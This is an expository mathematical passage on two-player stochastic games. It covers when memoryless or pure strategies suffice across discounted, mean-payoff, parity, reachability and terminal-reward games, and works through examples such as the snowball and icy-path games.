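When $\lambda$ is below 2/3, it is optimal for the maximiser to cash in and the minimiser to settle. Between 2/3 and about 0.847, the maximiser still cashes in, but the minimiser would send play back. For all $\lambda$ above about 0.847, the maximiser moves on and the minimiser sends play back.

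This happens in every finite turn-based game, because Blackwell's argument for one player works just as well for pairs of pure memoryless strategies: there are finitely many of them, so beyond some $\lambda_0<1$ no two of the payoff curves cross in any state. Choose one discount factor above $\lambda_0$. By Shapley's theorem it has an optimal pure memoryless pair $(\sigma^*,\tau^*)$, and so

$$\gamma_\lambda(\sigma,\tau^*)\;\le\;\gamma_\lambda(\sigma^*,\tau^*)\;\le\;\gamma_\lambda(\sigma^*,\tau)$$

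for all pure memoryless $\sigma$ and $\tau$. Since the curves no longer cross, the same inequalities hold for every larger discount factor. Letting $\lambda$ tend to 1 gives them for the mean payoff too.

Neither player gains by switching to another pure memoryless strategy. Strategies with memory don't help either, because a memoryless strategy always has a best reply that is pure and memoryless, so the pair is optimal against all strategies. The oscillating sequence does not affect the proof, which compares discounted and mean payoffs only for fixed Markov chains, where the running averages converge with probability 1.

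The first step of the argument fails in concurrent games because the optimal probabilities may change continuously with $\lambda$, which makes the list of candidate strategies infinite. By a theorem in Vrieze's chapter, if both players have optimal memoryless strategies for the mean payoff, the discounted value differs from the mean-payoff value by at most a constant times $1-\lambda$. From X, the difference is about a quarter of $1-\lambda$. In the snowball game it is about $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, which exceeds any constant multiple of $1-\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is close enough to 1, so at least one player in that game has no optimal memoryless strategy.

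In some concurrent games, however, any limit of discounted-optimal strategies is optimal for the mean payoff. This holds for the games Vrieze considers, in which every pair of memoryless strategies produces a Markov chain with a single recurrent class, which is a set of states that play eventually enters and then keeps revisiting. The snowball game is not one of them, because Found and Escaped are two separate recurrent classes.

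### Reachability and parity

A reachability game is a mean-payoff game with an absorbing target, so the theorem applies to it. Gimbert's slides also contain a direct proof, in which the two players have quite different tasks.

The minimiser can play optimally by always moving to a successor with the lowest value. Whatever the maximiser does, the expected value of the current state then never rises. The target has value 1, so the probability of reaching it is at most the value of the starting state.

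The maximiser cannot copy this rule, because play could then move forever among states of equal value without reaching the target. Gimbert's maximiser instead picks uniformly at random among the successors of highest value. Suppose play could get stuck in a set of states with positive value and no target. All the states that play keeps revisiting would have the same value $c$, and every best move of the maximiser would lead back among them. The minimiser could then keep play there unless the maximiser moved to a state worth less than $c$. So the maximiser could not obtain $c$ from these states, a contradiction.

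Gimbert leaves it as an exercise to turn this coin-tossing strategy into a pure one. One solution is for the maximiser to choose a best successor that brings play closer to the target.

For parity games, Gimbert and Zielonka's *Perfect Information Stochastic Priority Games* gives each priority $i$ its own discount factor $\lambda_i$. Whenever play visits a state of priority $i$, it stops with probability $1-\lambda_i$, and the maximiser then receives 1 if $i$ is even and 0 if it is odd. While all the factors are below 1, this is one of Shapley's stopping games, so both players have optimal pure memoryless strategies. The paper then lets the factors tend to 1 one after another, from the highest priority down to the lowest. At each step, the argument about finitely many pairs and rational functions gives a pure memoryless pair that remains optimal in the limit.

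The order of the limits matters. In a play that alternates between priorities 1 and 2, if both factors tend to 1 together, play stops at each priority with probability close to 1/2, and the expected payoff is about 1/2. If $\lambda_2$ goes to 1 first, play can stop only at priority 1, and the payoff is 0. This is the correct parity payoff, because the smallest recurring priority, 1, is odd.

Berthon, Katoen and Zhou (2025), in *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games*, replace these limits with fixed numbers. In their construction, every move into a state of even priority has a small chance of ending in a winning sink, and every move into a state of odd priority has a small chance of ending in a losing one, with larger chances for lower priorities. For suitable chances, every optimal strategy in the resulting reachability game is also optimal in the parity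 game, although the converse may fail. They take it as known that both games have pure memoryless optimal strategies, so the reduction gives a way to compute such strategies, not a new proof that they exist.

### From one player to two

All these arguments use facts about games with only one player and chance. *Optimal deterministic stationary strategies in perfect-information stochastic games with global preferences* (Gimbert and Zielonka, 2016) proves a lifting theorem showing that such facts are enough by themselves. Suppose that in every finite one-player game with a given payoff, the player has an optimal pure memoryless strategy, whether maximising or minimising. Then both players have optimal pure memoryless strategies in every finite turn-based game with that payoff. The preferences need not be numerical, since the theorem holds for any reflexive and transitive ranking of the probability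 distributions over reward sequences.

The proof is by induction on the number of surplus actions, where a state with $k$ actions contributes $k-1$. If only one player has any choices, the hypothesis about one-player games applies directly. Otherwise the maximiser has at least two actions at some state $\omega$. For each action $x$ there, let $G_x$ be the game in which $x$ is the only action at $\omega$. It has fewer surplus actions, so by induction it has an optimal pure memoryless pair $(\sigma_x,\tau_x)$.

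Now suppose the minimiser remembers the maximiser's last action at $\omega$ and, if it was $x$, plays $\tau_x$ until the next visit to $\omega$. Gimbert and Zielonka build this memory into the game by "splitting" the game at $\omega$. The split game has one copy of every state except $\omega$ for each action at $\omega$, and play can pass from the $x$-copies to the $y$-copies only through $\omega$. In the split game the minimiser's strategy is memoryless.

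Against this strategy, the maximiser faces only chance, so by hypothesis has a pure memoryless best reply. Let $x$ be the action that this reply always picks at $\omega$, and let the minimiser start in the $x$-copies. Play then never leaves them, so the minimiser plays $\tau_x$ throughout, and the maximiser gets no more than $\sigma_x$ yields against $\tau_x$ in $G_x$. Conversely, $\sigma_x$ guarantees this much in the original game, because it always picks $x$ at $\omega$ and so keeps play in $G_x$. Therefore $\sigma_x$ is a pure memoryless optimal strategy in the original game.

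The minimiser's strategy still uses memory. The minimiser also has a state with at least two actions, since otherwise this would be a one-player game. Repeating the argument at that state with the roles exchanged gives the minimiser an optimal pure memoryless strategy. Optimal strategies are interchangeable, so this strategy and the maximiser's form an optimal pair.

Combined with the one-player results from the first section, the lifting theorem settles all seven payoffs for turn-based games at once.

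The one-player games in the hypothesis have to include chance. Gimbert and Zielonka give an example by Florian Horn, in which the payoff is 1 if reward 1 occurs at least once and reward 2 never does, and 0 otherwise. Pure memoryless strategies suffice for this payoff in every game without chance. In Horn's game, a lone player can idle or try, and each try yields reward 1 or reward 2 with probability 1/2 each. The best strategy is to try once and then idle, which succeeds with probability 1/2. A memoryless strategy either never tries, and so never gets reward 1, or keeps trying with a fixed positive probability, and so gets reward 2 with probability 1. Every memoryless strategy, randomised or not, therefore has expected payoff 0.

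The theorem also requires the game to be turn-based. In the Big Match, each player alone with chance would have an optimal pure memoryless strategy, but when both play, the maximiser needs infinite memory. The induction fails at $\omega$ when both players choose there, because the maximiser may do worse by committing to a single action.

### When only one player can forget

For some payoffs, only one of the players can always play optimally without memory. A payoff is half-positional if the maximiser has an optimal pure memoryless strategy in every finite turn-based game. Gimbert and Kelmendi found two conditions that guarantee this property.

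- **Shift-invariance:** deleting or adding a finite beginning does not change the payoff of a play.
- **Submixing:** if a play $w$ is a shuffle of two plays $u$ and $v$, then $f(w)\le\max\{f(u),f(v)\}$. A shuffle cuts $u$ and $v$ into finite pieces and interleaves them in order.

Submixing means that the maximiser never gains by switching back and forth between two ways of playing. In Randour's example, a player wants to visit both $v_1$ and $v_2$ infinitely often. A play that always goes to $v_1$ loses, and so does a play that always goes to $v_2$, but a shuffle of the two wins. So this payoff is not submixing, and the player needs memory or randomisation.

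The opponent wants play to visit at least one of the two places only finitely often. If the opponent loses on both $u$ and $v$, then each visits both places infinitely often, and so does every shuffle of them. The opponent's payoff is therefore submixing, and it is also shift-invariant. So in every finite turn-based game with this objective, the opponent has an optimal pure memoryless strategy, even if the other player does not.

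The proof is another induction on the number of choices. Take a state $s$ where the maximiser has several actions, and split them into two groups. Let $G_0$ and $G_1$ be the games that keep only the first group and only the second group at $s$, respectively. By induction, the maximiser has an optimal pure memoryless strategy in each of these games, so it is enough to show that the value of $s$ in the full game is no larger than its value in the better of the two.

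To hold the maximiser to that value, the minimiser keeps one good strategy for each smaller game and uses whichever fits the maximiser's latest choice at $s$, resuming each where it left off. If the maximiser keeps switching, the play is a shuffle of a play of $G_0$ and a play of $G_1$, and submixing bounds its payoff by the larger of theirs. But this bounds only individual plays, and the expected maximum of two payoffs can exceed the maximum of their expectations. The minimiser's strategies must therefore be good after every history, not only at the start. Gimbert and Kelmendi call such strategies ε-subgame-perfect and prove that they exist for every shift-invariant payoff. In their construction, the player follows an ε-optimal strategy, but forgets the past and restarts it whenever its continuation after the current history is worse than $2\varepsilon$-optimal. With probability 1, the player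 restarts only finitely often.

The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The discounted payoff is not shift-invariant, for instance, yet both players can forget the past.

The mean payoff is submixing when defined with the upper limit of the running averages, because the average over a shuffle is a weighted average of the two separate averages. It is not submixing when defined with the lower limit. The block sequence from before and the same sequence with 0s and 1s exchanged each have lower limit 1/3, but alternating between them one reward at a time gives averages that tend to 1/2. Gimbert and Zielonka handle the lower limit by noting that the averages converge with probability 1 once the players use pure memoryless strategies. A lone maximiser's optimal pure memoryless strategy for the upper limit therefore has the same expected payoff for the lower limit, and is optimal there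 too.

### A fixed amount of memory

The lifting theorem does not extend to finite memory in general. Randour and four colleagues found objectives for which each player has an optimal finite-memory strategy in every one-player game, but some two-player game requires infinite memory. The induction passes to larger games, the splits, so if the memory a player needs depends on the game, it may grow during the induction.

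The extension does hold when the same memory skeleton works for every game. A memory skeleton is an automaton that reads only the labels of the moves, such as rewards or priorities, and not the states. A skeleton with two memory states is enough for visiting both $v_1$ and $v_2$ infinitely often, because it only has to record which one is due next. *Arena-Independent Finite-Memory Determinacy in Stochastic Games* (Bouyer, Oualhadj and colleagues, 2021) proves that if pure strategies built on one skeleton suffice for both players in all one-player stochastic games, they suffice in all two-player stochastic games. The proof adds the skeleton's memory to the states of the game, which makes the strategies memoryless, and then applies an induction on choices to the enlarged games. An earlier paper by Randour's group had proved the same result for games without chance.

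The result covers every objective that a finite automaton can check by reading the play. A parity automaton can check any such objective, and running it alongside the game turns the objective into a parity objective, for which memoryless strategies suffice.

Chance can increase the memory a player needs. Suppose the maximiser wants the highest possible probability that the discounted sum of the rewards is at least 0, not the highest expected sum, as in the problem Shapley solved. Memoryless strategies suffice for this in games without chance, but Bouyer and colleagues show that no single skeleton works for all games with chance. A player with a small shortfall should take a likely small gain, while one with a large shortfall needs an unlikely large gain, and larger games can produce more different shortfalls.

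### A coin instead of a memory

The visitor who wants to see both $v_1$ and $v_2$ infinitely often can also do without memory by tossing a coin at the centre. If the coin sends play to $v_1$ with probability $p$, where $0 < p < 1$, the next $n$ trips all miss $v_1$ with probability $(1-p)^n$, which tends to 0. So play returns to $v_1$ with probability 1, and the same argument applies after each return. It also applies to $v_2$, so the visitor wins with probability 1.

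The coin is not quite as good as one bit of memory. A player who alternates wins on every play and never makes two trips in a row to the same place. A player who flips a coin loses on some plays, such as the one that goes to $v_1$ every time, although these have total probability 0. The waiting time between visits to a given place also has no upper bound. With a fair coin, ten misses in a row have probability about one in a thousand, so they almost surely occur infinitely often in an infinite play. A controller that has to serve two clients without long delays would do better to store whose turn it is.

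Randomness cannot always replace memory. In Horn's game the player must try exactly once, and a memoryless randomized strategy cannot ensure that.

### Concurrent games that behave like turn-based ones

Some concurrent games allow pure memoryless strategies too, even though both players choose at once. Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2021), in *From Local to Global Determinacy in Concurrent Graph Games*, found a condition on the individual states that ensures this. They describe the choice in each state by a game form, which is a table whose entries are outcomes without payoffs. An outcome here is a lottery over next states. A game form is determined if, for every way of declaring some outcomes good for the row player and the rest bad, there is a row of good outcomes only or a column of bad outcomes only. Here are two examples:

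$$\begin{pmatrix}x&y\\y&x\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad\begin{pmatrix}x&x&z\\x&y&y\\z&y&z\end{pmatrix}$$

The 2×2 table is not determined, because if $x$ is good and $y$ is bad, every row and every column contains both a good and a bad outcome. The 3×3 table is determined, although neither player controls the outcome alone. For example, if $x$ is the only good outcome, the third column contains only bad outcomes. If $x$ and $y$ are good, the second row contains only good outcomes.

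Every turn-based state has a determined game form. The state House in the house game does not, because it becomes the 2×2 table if we declare Found and a meeting in the cellar good for the searcher.

Bordais and colleagues compare a concurrent game with its sequential version, in which the row player moves first at every state and the column player replies after seeing the move. In general this gives the column player a large advantage. In the house game, for example, it lowers the searcher's probability of success from $\sqrt2-1$ to 0. If every local game form is determined, however, the two versions have the same value.

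Suppose the column player has a good strategy for the sequential version, with a reply to each row. In the 3×3 table, let the replies lead to $x$ after row 1, to $x$ after row 2 and to $y$ after row 3. Every row then contains an outcome from the set $\{x,y\}$. Since the table is determined, some column lies entirely inside this set, in this case the second column, with entries $x$, $y$, $y$. By playing this column without seeing the row, the column player reaches only outcomes that could also have arisen in the sequential game. This translation uses no additional memory. Since the sequential version is turn-based, both players in a finite concurrent parity game with determined local game forms therefore have optimal pure memoryless strategies.

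Discounted games work the same way if the rewards depend only on the outcomes. In Shapley's matrix game at a state, let $t$ be the largest number for which some row has all its entries at least $t$. For any threshold above $t$ no such row exists, so by determinacy some column has all its entries below that threshold. Some column therefore has no entry above $t$. Hence the matrix game has value $t$, and neither player needs to randomise.

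Bordais and colleagues also show that the condition on the tables cannot be weakened. For any game form that is not determined, and any objective that some plays satisfy and others do not, there is a game without chance in which neither player has a winning pure strategy, even with unlimited memory. This game uses the form in its only non-trivial state.

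## Least-fixed-point proofs: concurrent reachability games

Concurrent reachability games need a different proof from turn-based ones because the players may have to randomise. The proof still uses Shapley's idea of one matrix game per state, but without discounting, and it must handle equations that may have many solutions.

### The equations

Take a finite concurrent game with some target states, and let $x$ assign a number $x_s\ge 0$ to every state. These numbers serve as continuation values in a matrix game at each state $s$, whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is

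$$M_s(x)[a,b]=\sum_{s'}\delta(s,a,b)(s')\,x_{s'}.$$

The operator $P$ replaces $x_s$ by 1 if $s$ is a target state and by $\operatorname{val}M_s(x)$ otherwise. There are no stage payoffs, since only reaching the target counts. The equations for the game are $x=P(x)$.

Like the Shapley operator, $P$ is continuous and preserves order. Without discounting it is not a contraction, so the equations may have several solutions. For example, a losing state that play can never leave has the equation $x=x$, which every number solves, although the probability of reaching the target from that state is 0.

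Setting such states to 0 by hand does not solve the problem. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) shows this with an icy version of the snowball game. A runner behind a rock wants to get home dry, and a thrower has one snowball. At each stage the runner runs or hides while the thrower throws or waits. A throw hits the runner if the runner runs. If the runner hides, the throw misses and the runner gets home dry. If the runner runs while the thrower waits, the runner gets home dry, falls and gets wet, or stays behind the rock, each with probability 1/3. If the runner hides and the thrower waits, nothing changes.

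Write $x$ for the number at the rock, with 1 for home and 0 for wet. With the rows in the order run, hide and the columns in the order throw, wait, the matrix game is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&\frac{1+x}{3}\\[3pt]1&x\end{pmatrix}.$$

If $x$ is at least 1/2, then in both columns hiding is at least as good as running, so the thrower waits and the matrix game has value $x$. So every number between 1/2 and 1 solves the equation. Below 1/2 the value of the matrix game is $(1+x)/(4-2x)$, which is larger than $x$, so there are no smaller solutions.

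### Iterating from zero

Let $u_0$ be 1 at the target states and 0 elsewhere, and let $u_{n+1}=P(u_n)$. By backward induction, $u_n(s)$ is the value of the game in which the maximiser must reach the target within $n$ moves. The numbers for the runner on the icy path are as follows.

| Moves left | Value at the rock | Probability of running now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no choice to make |
| 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.75 |
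| 2 | 5/14 ≈ 0.357 | 0.643 |
| 3 | 19/46 ≈ 0.413 | 0.587 |
| 4 | 65/146 ≈ 0.445 | 0.555 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The vectors $u_n$ never decrease, because an extra move cannot hurt the maximiser, and their entries never exceed 1. They therefore converge to some vector $q$, and since $P$ is continuous, $P(q)=q$.

$q$ is also the least solution. Let $x\ge0$ be any other solution. Then $u_0\le x$, because $x$ is 1 at the target. Applying $P$ to both sides $n$ times preserves the order and leaves $x$ unchanged, so $u_n\le x$ for every $n$, and hence $q\le x$.

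This gives half of the proof that $q$ is the value of the game. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is an $n$ for which $u_n$ is larger than $q-\varepsilon$ in every state. A maximiser who plays the $n$-move game optimally reaches the target with probability at least $q-\varepsilon$. This strategy depends on the number of moves left, so it is not memoryless. The other half is to show that the minimiser can keep the probability of reaching the target at or below $q$.

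The extra solutions cause trouble for algorithms. Iterating from 0 gives lower bounds that converge to the value, but not how far they are from it, and Grobelna and colleagues warn that stopping when two successive iterates are close can give an arbitrarily bad answer. Iterating from above gives upper bounds, but on the icy path these start at 1 and stay there, because the runner has no local reason to leave an end component. Grobelna and colleagues' algorithm lowers the upper bound inside such components to what the maximiser can get by leaving, which makes the two bounds meet.

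### The minimiser's optimal strategy

Etessami and Yannakakis (2008), in *Recursive Concurrent Stochastic Games*, prove the minimiser's half for games with a call stack. Without calls, their proof becomes very short. Let $x\ge0$ be any solution of the equations, and let the minimiser play, in each state $s$, an optimal mixed action of the matrix game $M_s(x)$. This is a memoryless strategy. Then, whatever the maximiser does and however much the maximiser remembers,

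$$\Pr\nolimits_s(\text{target within }k\text{ moves})\;\le\;x_s\qquad\text{for every }k.$$

The proof is by induction on $k$. With no moves left, the probability of reaching the target is 1 at the target, where $x_s=1$, and 0 elsewhere, where $x_s\ge0$. Suppose the bound holds for $k$ moves, and take a state $s$ outside the target with $k+1$ moves left. By hypothesis, the maximiser reaches the target from the next state $s'$ with probability at most $x_{s'}$, so the probability from $s$ is at most the expected value of $x_{s'}$. The minimiser's first move is an optimal mixed action in $M_s(x)$, so this expected value is at most $\operatorname{val}M_s(x)=x_s$. Letting $k\to\infty$ extends the bound to the probability of ever reaching the target.

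When $x=q$, the minimiser holds the maximiser to at most $q$, and the maximiser can guarantee $q-\varepsilon$ by counting moves. So the game has value $q$, and the minimiser's memoryless strategy is optimal. Etessami and Yannakakis use a general determinacy theorem to show that the value exists, but in a finite game the move-counting strategies make that theorem unnecessary.

The minimiser has to use the least solution. On the icy path with $x=1/2$, the thrower's only optimal column is to wait, and a thrower who always waits holds the runner to 1/2. With $x=1$ the rows of the matrix are $(0,\tfrac23)$ and $(1,1)$, and every column is optimal for the thrower, including a throw at the start. If the thrower does throw at the start, a runner who hides gets home for certain. The induction remains correct, but it only shows that the runner's probability of getting home is at most 1.

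### Where the argument breaks for the maximiser

The corresponding induction fails for a maximiser who plays optimally in each local game $M_s(q)$. It would have to show that the maximiser reaches the target from state $s$ within $k$ moves with probability at least $q_s$. The inductive step still works, but the base case $k=0$ is false because the probability of reaching the target with no moves left is 0 in every state outside it, while $q_s$ may be positive.

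Nor does it help to look at long plays. Locally optimal play ensures that the expected value of the current state never falls, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[q(s_n)\big]\;\ge\;q(s_0)\qquad\text{for every }n.$$

But the left side is the leftover term from Shapley's proof, which need not vanish without discounting. In this term, a state with value 1/2 counts as 1/2 even if play never reaches the target from there.

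Both possibilities occur in the icy-path game. With $x=1/2$ the rows are $(0,\tfrac12)$ and $(1,\tfrac12)$, so running with any probability $p$ between 0 and 1/2 is locally optimal. A runner who takes $p=0$ hides forever and never gets home if the thrower waits forever. Any positive $p$ up to 1/2 guarantees the runner at least 1/2. The runner gets home with probability $1-p\ge\tfrac12$ against a thrower who always throws, and with probability exactly 1/2 against one who always waits. As before, only these two replies need checking. Grobelna and colleagues write that the runner can only come close to 1/2 in this game, but by this calculation the runner can guarantee it exactly. In the original snowball game, without the ice, hiding is the only locally optimal action and the runner has no optimal strategy.

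Parthasarathy missed this asymmetry in *Discounted, Positive, and Noncooperative Stochastic Games* (1973), which considers finite games with non-negative rewards whose expected total stays below a fixed bound. A reachability game is of this kind, with a single reward of 1 on reaching the target. Parthasarathy's theorem states that such a game has a value and that both players have optimal memoryless strategies, which is right about the minimiser but wrong about the maximiser. The error is in a lemma, which states that a state to which play keeps returning must have value 0, since otherwise the total payoff would be unbounded. The lemma fails when the runner always hides and the thrower always waits, because play then keeps returning to a state of value 1 but the total payoff is 0.

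Kumar and Shiau (1981) revisited the existence question in *Existence of Value and Randomized Strategies in Zero-Sum Discrete-Time Stochastic Dynamic Games*. Nowak's *Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Borel State Spaces* gives a version for infinite state spaces, with the two players' roles stated correctly. Under some continuity and compactness conditions, the value is the smallest non-negative solution of the equations, and the minimiser has an optimal memoryless strategy.

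### Discounting as a reason to hurry

Discounting gives the maximiser a reason not to delay reaching the target. Let reaching the target after $t$ moves be worth $\lambda^t$, where $\lambda<1$. By Shapley's theorem, this discounted game has a value $v_\lambda$, and the maximiser has an optimal memoryless strategy $\sigma_\lambda$.

Now use $\sigma_\lambda$ in the original game. Since $\lambda^t\le1$, the probability of reaching the target is at least the expected discounted payoff, which is at least $v_\lambda$ against every opponent. It remains to show that $v_\lambda$ is close to $q$ when $\lambda$ is close to 1. Given ε, choose $n$ such that $u_n\ge q-\varepsilon/2$ in every state. The maximiser's optimal strategy for the $n$-move game reaches the target within $n$ moves with probability at least $u_n$, so in the discounted game it earns at least $\lambda^n u_n$. Hence

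$$v_\lambda\;\ge\;\lambda^n u_n\;\ge\;u_n-(1-\lambda^n)\;\ge\;q-\varepsilon$$

as soon as $1-\lambda^n\le\varepsilon/2$. For such a $\lambda$, the memoryless strategy $\sigma_\lambda$ is ε-optimal from every state. Strategy improvement, which betters a memoryless strategy step by step, gives a second proof.

In the snowball game without ice, discounting removes the runner's need to count moves. A runner who has 100 moves can get home with probability 100/101 by running with probability 1/101 on the first move, 1/100 on the next, and so on up to 1/2 on the last. A runner who uses the discounted strategy for $\lambda=0.9999$ runs with probability 1/101 at every stage and is guaranteed the same probability of getting home. However, if the thrower always waits, this runner needs 101 stages on average, and no fixed number of stages is certain to be enough.

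The proof uses the finiteness of the state space to pick a single $n$ for all states. With infinitely many states, the iterates may not converge uniformly across states, and then $n$ and $\lambda$ depend on the initial state. Nowak's theorem accordingly gives the maximiser an ε-optimal strategy that depends on both the current and initial states. Nowak also notes that with countably many states the maximiser may have no ε-optimal memoryless strategy, even if the value is bounded.

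With infinitely many states, even a single player may lack an optimal strategy. In an example from Parthasarathy, a player at position $n$ can either stop and collect $n/(n+1)$ or move on to position $n+1$. The value is 1 from every position, but a player who stops gets less than 1 and one who never stops gets 0.

### Safety games

The safety player in a finite concurrent game is the minimiser of a reachability game, and so always has an optimal memoryless strategy, while the opponent may have only ε-optimal memoryless strategies. The two players' values add up to 1 in each state, so the vector of safety values is the greatest solution of its equations between 0 and 1. Iteration starting with 1 in every safe state converges to this solution from above.

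The minimiser's proof works for any choice of optimal mixed actions in the local games at the value vector, so stalling cannot hurt the safety player, who wins if play never reaches the target. *Beyond Optimality* (Asadi, Brice and Henzinger, 2026) states the same result for all terminal-reward games whose rewards are 0 or negative, where the maximiser's locally optimal strategies are always optimal.

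However, an optimal strategy can still lose with probability 1. In the snowball game without ice, the runner's value is 1, so the thrower cannot guarantee any positive probability of winning, and every strategy of the thrower is trivially optimal. Against a memoryless thrower, the runner can succeed with probability 1 by running if the thrower never throws, and otherwise hiding until the throw. But suppose the thrower secretly tosses a coin at the start and, depending on the result, either never throws or throws with probability 1/2 at every stage. Then every reply succeeds with probability below 1, although some come arbitrarily close to 1.

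Asadi and colleagues call such a strategy hyperoptimal. No finite-memory strategy is hyperoptimal, because the opponent always has a best reply that brings the payoff back to the value. But when all rewards are 0 or negative and a hyperoptimal strategy exists, there is also a simple one in which the player secretly tosses a coin for each state at the start to choose which of two optimal memoryless strategies to follow there.

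### Terminal rewards of either sign

In *Recursive Games*, Everett (1955) proved that every finite terminal-reward game, with rewards of either sign, has a value and that both players have ε-optimal memoryless strategies. The paper was discussed at a Princeton conference in 1955 and appeared in print in 1957. Everett uses "recursive" for a collection of games in which the outcome of each is either a payment or another game in the collection, a meaning unrelated to call stacks.

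The equations are the same as before, except that $x$ now equals the reward at each absorbing state. But when rewards of both signs occur, the value may be neither the least nor the greatest solution. An endless play has payoff 0, which is bad for the maximiser in a state with a positive value and good in a state with a negative one. The maximiser should therefore try to reach an absorbing state when the value is positive, but may delay when it is negative.

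Everett's way of handling this, as Thuijsman, in *Recursive Games*, presents it, uses two sets of vectors. The set $C_1$ contains the vectors $x$ with

$$P(x)_s>x_s\ \text{ where } x_s>0,\qquad P(x)_s\ge x_s\ \text{ where } x_s\le0,$$

for every non-absorbing state $s$. The set $C_2$ is its mirror image, with $P(x)_s<x_s$ where $x_s<0$ and $P(x)_s\le x_s$ where $x_s\ge0$. Everett proved that the closures of $C_1$ and $C_2$ have exactly one point in common, and that this point is the value.

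Each vector $x$ in $C_1$ gives payoffs that the maximiser can guarantee with a memoryless strategy. In each state $s$, the maximiser plays an optimal mixed action of $M_s(x)$. The expected value of $x$ at the current state then never falls, and every visit to a non-absorbing state with $x_s>0$ raises it by at least some fixed amount $g>0$. Since $x$ is bounded, the expected number of such visits is finite. So with probability 1, play either reaches an absorbing state or eventually remains in states with $x_s\le0$. In the second case the payoff is 0, which is at least $x_s$ in each of those states. The expected payoff is therefore at least the value of $x$ at the starting state. If $x$ lies within ε of the value of the game, this strategy is ε-optimal, and the minimiser can use $C_2$ in the same way.

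Thuijsman illustrates the two sets with a game that has one non-absorbing state and the local matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}x&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

in which play repeats if both players choose their first action and otherwise ends with the payment shown. Every $x$ from 1 to 2 solves the equation. The set $C_1$ consists of all numbers below 1 and $C_2$ of all numbers from 1 upwards, so the value is 1. For $x=0.9$, the maximiser's optimal mixed action picks the top row with probability $1/2.1$, about 0.476. In the full game this yields 1 if the minimiser always plays left and 0.952 if the minimiser plays right, which is indeed more than 0.9.

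In a reachability game, the discounted values $v_\lambda$ from the previous proof belong to $C_1$. They satisfy $v_\lambda=\lambda P(v_\lambda)$ outside the target, so $P(v_\lambda)$ is strictly larger than $v_\lambda$ wherever $v_\lambda$ is positive. For negative values the inequality is reversed, because discounting makes a later loss smaller. Thuijsman describes a proof by himself and Vrieze that also handles negative values. It uses a sequence of discount factors tending to 1 along which the maximiser's discounted-optimal strategies converge. In states with positive value the maximiser uses the discounted-optimal action for some fixed $\lambda$, and in all other states the limit of those actions. The resulting memoryless strategy is ε-optimal if $\lambda$ is close enough to 1.

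Another of Thuijsman's examples has two non-absorbing states with opposite interests. In state 1, if both players choose their first action, play moves to state 2. If they choose differently, the minimiser pays 1 and the game ends, and if both choose their second action, it ends with no payment. State 2 has the same rules, except that the maximiser pays and play moves back to state 1. The equations are

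$$x_1=\operatorname{val}\begin{pmatrix}x_2&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\frac{1}{2-x_2},\qquad x_2=\operatorname{val}\begin{pmatrix}x_1&-1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}=\frac{-1}{2+x_1}.$$

Substituting one into the other gives $x_1^2+2x_1-1=0$, the equation of the house game, so the values are $\sqrt2-1$ and $1-\sqrt2$. Both players choose their first action with probability $\sqrt2-1$ in both states. These strategies are exactly optimal, because if either player randomises this way, the game ends with probability 1 whatever the other player does.

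Everett's theorem also covers games with infinite action sets, which have a value if every local game does. In these games, a player is guaranteed to have memoryless ε-optimal strategies only under further conditions, such as having optimal strategies in the local games at the value vector. Finite matrix games always meet these conditions. *Recursive matrix games* proves the theorem differently, by induction. Secchi (1997) extends the result to games in which only finitely many states have a value above their utility. In a terminal-reward game, this means a value above 0, the payoff of endless play.

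Discounted games also fit into this class, since the analysis of any Shapley game reduces to that of a terminal-reward game (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Recursive game*). One reduction ends play with probability $1-\lambda$ after each stage, as before, but pays out only the last stage's reward, so the expected payment is the discounted payoff. No such reduction turns the Big Match into a terminal-reward game, because its mean payoff depends on rewards received during play.

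## Counterexamples: where memoryless strategies fall short

A player who forgets the past loses very little in the snowball game, but far more in the Big Match and some other games.

### Home dry, almost certainly

In the snowball game without ice, a runner who runs while the thrower waits always gets home dry. Suppose the runner runs with probability $\varepsilon$ in every round. If the thrower throws in round $n$, counting from 0, the snowball hits only if the runner hid in every earlier round and runs in this one, which happens with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Otherwise the runner gets home dry. If the thrower never throws, the runner gets home with probability 1. So the runner wins with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Grobelna and colleagues give $\varepsilon^n$ as the probability of a hit in a later round $n$, which is too small, but their bound of $1-\varepsilon$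 is right.

The runner has no strategy that wins with probability 1 against every thrower. A runner who never runs does not win against a thrower who never throws. For any other runner, there is a first round in which the probability $p$ of running is positive. A thrower who knows the strategy waits for that round, throws, and hits with probability $p$.

This thrower has to know what the runner is going to do. Asadi and colleagues describe a single strategy that keeps every runner's probability of winning below 1. Counting rounds from 0, the thrower throws in round $n$ with probability $2^{-n-2}$ (1/4, then 1/8, then 1/16 and so on). A runner who never runs stays behind the rock forever with probability about 0.578, the chance that the thrower never throws. A runner who runs may be hit, though the risk can be small. A runner who hides for ten rounds and then runs loses with probability about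 1 in 7,000.

This strategy is hyperoptimal, and it needs infinite memory because it depends on the round number. Asadi and colleagues treat the secret coin toss from the previous section, between never throwing and throwing with probability 1/2 in every round, as the same strategy, but the two differ slightly. With the coin, $2^{-n-2}$ is the overall probability of a throw in round $n$. The probability given that the thrower still has the snowball is $1/(2^{n+1}+2)$, which starts at 1/4, 1/6, 1/10. With the coin, the thrower keeps the snowball forever with probability 1/2 instead of 0.578.

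### When neither player can do better

The thrower can have a hyperoptimal strategy only if the runner has no optimal one, since an optimal strategy for the runner would keep the thrower from getting more than the value. The converse does not hold in general. Asadi and colleagues use explosive snowballs to show that one player can lack an optimal strategy while the other lacks a hyperoptimal one.

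The thrower's payoff is −1 if the runner gets home dry and 0 if the snowball hits or the players stay put forever. An explosive snowball partly hits a hiding runner, so throwing at one pays −0.5 instead of −1. The value of this game is −0.5. The thrower guarantees this value by throwing with probability 1/2 in every round. The runner can hold the thrower to at most slightly above −0.5, by as little as the runner likes, by running with a small enough probability in every round.

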